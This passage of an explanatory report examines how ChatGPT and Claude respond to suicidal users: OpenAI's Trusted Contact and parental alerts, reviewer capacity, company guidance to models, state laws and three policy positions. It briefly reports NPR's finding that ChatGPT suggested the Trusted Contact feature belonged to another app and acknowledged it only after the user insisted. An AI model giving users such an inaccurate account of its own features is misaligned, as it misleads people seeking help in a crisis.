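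That order of steps follows from comparing each response with the next mildest. If three in four callers in serious danger will cooperate when a counsellor works to gain their agreement, a police visit adds little for those three and risks arrest, injury or worse, though it might help the fourth a lot. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* notes these risks of emergency calls. Some services won't make an exception even for the fourth caller. Trans Lifeline, a helpline run by transgender people, does not send emergency services without the caller's consent, because it believes its callers would otherwise stop calling.

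An assistant can copy the conversational part of this practice by asking for cooperation and continuing to ask in different ways. It has no equivalent of the final step, because it can't hear a user's voice or trace an address. A wrong guess about whether the user is cooperating would also be hard to detect from text alone. OpenAI's alerts for self-harm go to a relative or friend instead.

### Trusted Contact

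An adult who uses ChatGPT can name one person for OpenAI to notify in a crisis. OpenAI describes the procedure as follows:

1. The user nominates another adult in the settings.
2. That person has a week to accept the invitation. The feature stays off unless they do.
3. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
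4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation, usually, OpenAI hopes, within an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It leaves out the chat itself.

This design lowers *H* because the user chose the contact while calm, knows that a notice may be coming, and keeps the transcript private. A friend who turns up needlessly will also usually do less damage than a police officer, so the threshold for notifying the friend can reasonably be much lower than the threshold for calling the police.

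The third step may do the most good, because it happens immediately and is the kind of suggestion that Varadarajan and colleagues linked to users contacting someone they trusted. The notice can easily arrive late. Severe suicidal episodes often last only an hour or two, and an hour's wait for a reviewer, plus the time the friend takes to see a text, could take that long.

#### Finding the feature

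In September 2026, four months after the launch of ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, NPR found that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter, her editor or several other users. It also didn't mention the feature to a colleague who opened a new account. When the reporter asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after she insisted. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact was not yet available in voice chats, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

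By then it could be too late to set up the feature, since the contact has to accept first. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, found the steps simple but thought she might find them harder to follow if she were very upset. People in her focus groups, many of whom had survived suicide attempts, had asked for a feature like this.

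These people already knew how much human company could help them. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone will sign up, because people seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden. Sophie Rottenberg might have been one of them. OpenAI said adoption had been good but gave NPR no figures.

#### Parental alerts

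Parents with linked accounts get similar notices about teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received two across 450 prompts, neither from a new account, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). These figures don't show how many emergencies OpenAI missed, because one alert can cover a whole conversation and some prompts may not have called for one.

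Which accounts triggered alerts is more worrying than how many alerts there were. Youth AI Safety Institute testers got alerts only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. If that is right, the system is least likely to warn parents about a teenager whose suicidal thoughts began last week, even though people are most likely to act on such thoughts soon after they begin.

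Another possible explanation is that some links were not yet active, as OpenAI objected, although the testers said several were. Reviewers might also have recognised a new account full of crises as a test. OpenAI's logs could show which explanation is correct, because they would record whether the software flagged the messages and what the reviewers then decided.

The same testers found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made to teenagers. Nepal and colleagues found a near-perfect referral rate in first replies about suicide, but the testers also covered psychosis, mania and eating disorders, for which a chatbot may be less likely to suggest a helpline. However, Tom Siegel, who led the tests, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that crisis replies had become shorter and better in substance since OpenAI introduced its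 mode for teenagers.

#### Whether reviewers can keep up

Both kinds of notice depend on human reviewers, who are already overstretched, according to Pulitzer Center reporting, and the number of users is still growing. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 0.15% of them still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is more than 1.5 million people a week.

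For Trusted Contact, OpenAI only needs to review those with a contact. If one in a hundred had one and each review took ten minutes (both figures are invented), the 15,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 60 full-time staff. Keeping every wait under an hour on busy nights would take more. If OpenAI took Wilcox's advice and half of all users signed up, it would need about 3,000 staff. A low sign-up rate may be the main reason OpenAI can afford to promise a review within an hour.

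### What OpenAI and Anthropic have told their models to do

In the first version of its Model Spec, a 2024 document setting out how its models should behave, OpenAI directed them to assume that a user who talks about self-harm is thinking about it and not acting on it. The models were to let the user guide the conversation. If the danger was imminent, they were also to add crisis resources and urge the user to get help.

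OpenAI said in April 2026 that ChatGPT gives local crisis resources, encourages people to turn to professionals or loved ones, and directs them to emergency help only in the most serious cases.

OpenAI also wants the response to depend on earlier conversations. In OpenAI's own tests of its safety summaries, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, though these figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. Graders gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

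Anthropic set out its main rules in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even when the business that runs the service has restricted Claude to other subjects. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. The student could ask for this in order to complain without being told to seek professional help.

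The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best policy for all of them. This is close to the threshold rule. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer can do little harm.

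Crisis resources don't depend on Claude's judgement alone. In December 2025, Anthropic described separate software that scans conversations in its Claude app for possible suicidal thoughts and shows a banner with ways to reach human support. The banner also appears for fiction about suicide, but it does a novelist little harm because Claude can keep helping with the chapter.

The two companies agree on most of what an assistant should write, but they differ more over whom the company may contact about a suicidal user. OpenAI has built a way to reach a friend or parent, while Anthropic, whose app is for adults only, announced nothing similar when it set out its approach. OpenAI's system gives users a chance of rescue, though that depends on the software, the reviewers and whether the friend or parent can be reached. Claude's users don't have that chance, but they can be more certain that nobody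 will hear about their suicidal thoughts.

### What California and New York require

Two American states require companion chatbot operators to refer some users to crisis services. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and to refer those users to a crisis service such as 988. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts.

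According to Krishnan and colleagues, California also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and, from July 2027, annual reports to the state. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals, but not how many users called or what happened to them. Whether either law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude depends on how courts read the definitions. California's definition is broader because it is based partly on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs.

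The student's complaint about her exam would not trigger a referral. The widower's wish not to wake up probably would, because passive ideation is usually considered a kind of suicidal ideation, though neither law defines the term. The woman with a plan for tonight would be entitled to the same referral as the widower. Krishnan and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that rules like California's are turning the difference between distress and active planning into a legal requirement, since an operator could comply by measuring every user's thoughts carefully and then giving them all the same referral.

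Neither law requires or forbids an assistant to ask a question, keep talking or tell another person. Both set a minimum and leave the rest to the developer. Canada's proposed law is less flexible because it would make chatbots interrupt the conversation.

The penalties are more one-sided. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the law, and Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. An operator pays nothing for a needless referral, so a cautious company will set the threshold low and give the number to anyone who sounds unhappy. This does little harm if the number appears in a banner while the conversation continues. But if a company decides it is safest to show the number and end the conversation, the law will have encouraged a response with a negative *B*.

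### Three positions

#### Always signpost

Some people think an assistant should give crisis resources whenever a user mentions suicide or sounds desperate. This reaches people who hide a plan, including the 20 in the invented example who answered no. It doesn't rely on a model's judgement, and a regulator can check whether it happened. Most users in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey approved of it. A line of text is so easy to include that it may be justified even if only a few people ever call.

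Critics reply that giving a helpline number can take the place of a conversation. A developer whose assistant shows the number has met its legal duty and may feel it has done its part, even though the user is still in the conversation and still afraid of hospital. If referring users to helplines did work, the helplines would need to grow. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* puts contacts with 988 at 8.3 million between June 2024 and July 2025, or about 150,000 a week. If one in ten of the 1.5 million ChatGPT users contacted a crisis line each week, the world's helplines would get as many extra contacts as 988 now handles.

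#### Escalate only on intent or a plan

Others would keep the conversation private unless the user states some intent to act or a plan. Intent and planning are among the best predictors of an attempt, and a user can understand the rule in advance. The widower could then write honestly every night without wondering whether his daughter will get a text. Many people confide in an assistant because they fear what a professional would do, and a clear limit on disclosure protects that trust.

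The rule fails people who act without reporting a plan, and they account for a large share of attempts. It also gives users a reason to leave things out, since anyone who knows that the word "tonight" will bring a friend to the door can avoid it. OpenAI abandoned a strict checklist for violence after Tumbler Ridge for a similar reason.

#### Grade by context

Krishnan and colleagues want the response to increase with each of their four tiers. They point out that the same words can indicate different levels of risk depending on a person's plan, means, history and circumstances, and that a system that can't tell the difference will either overreact to most people or underreact to a few. This position fits the threshold rule best, because under it a first mention of a method, or a sudden need to rehome a dog, can be a reason to do more.

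Matching the response to the risk also demands the most of the assistant. Even the best model in Krishnan and colleagues' own test often chose the wrong tier. Using context requires memory, so a company has to keep notes on its users' worst moments, and some of those notes will be wrong. Two people who write the same sentence may get different treatment and never learn why. An assistant can reduce these problems by asking questions before it chooses a tier, and by keeping the tiers close enough that an error of one tier does little harm. Offering a safety plan to someone who needed only sympathy is a small mistake compared with texting her mother.

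The first two positions are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest, since one is about showing a helpline number and the other is about telling somebody else. A developer could use a graded system with two steps, showing the number to everyone who mentions suicide and notifying a contact only when a user reports a plan. The remaining dispute is whether an assistant should also act on clues that no list contains, such as the dog. A counsellor would, but if unsure, they can hear how the caller sounds when the subject comes up.
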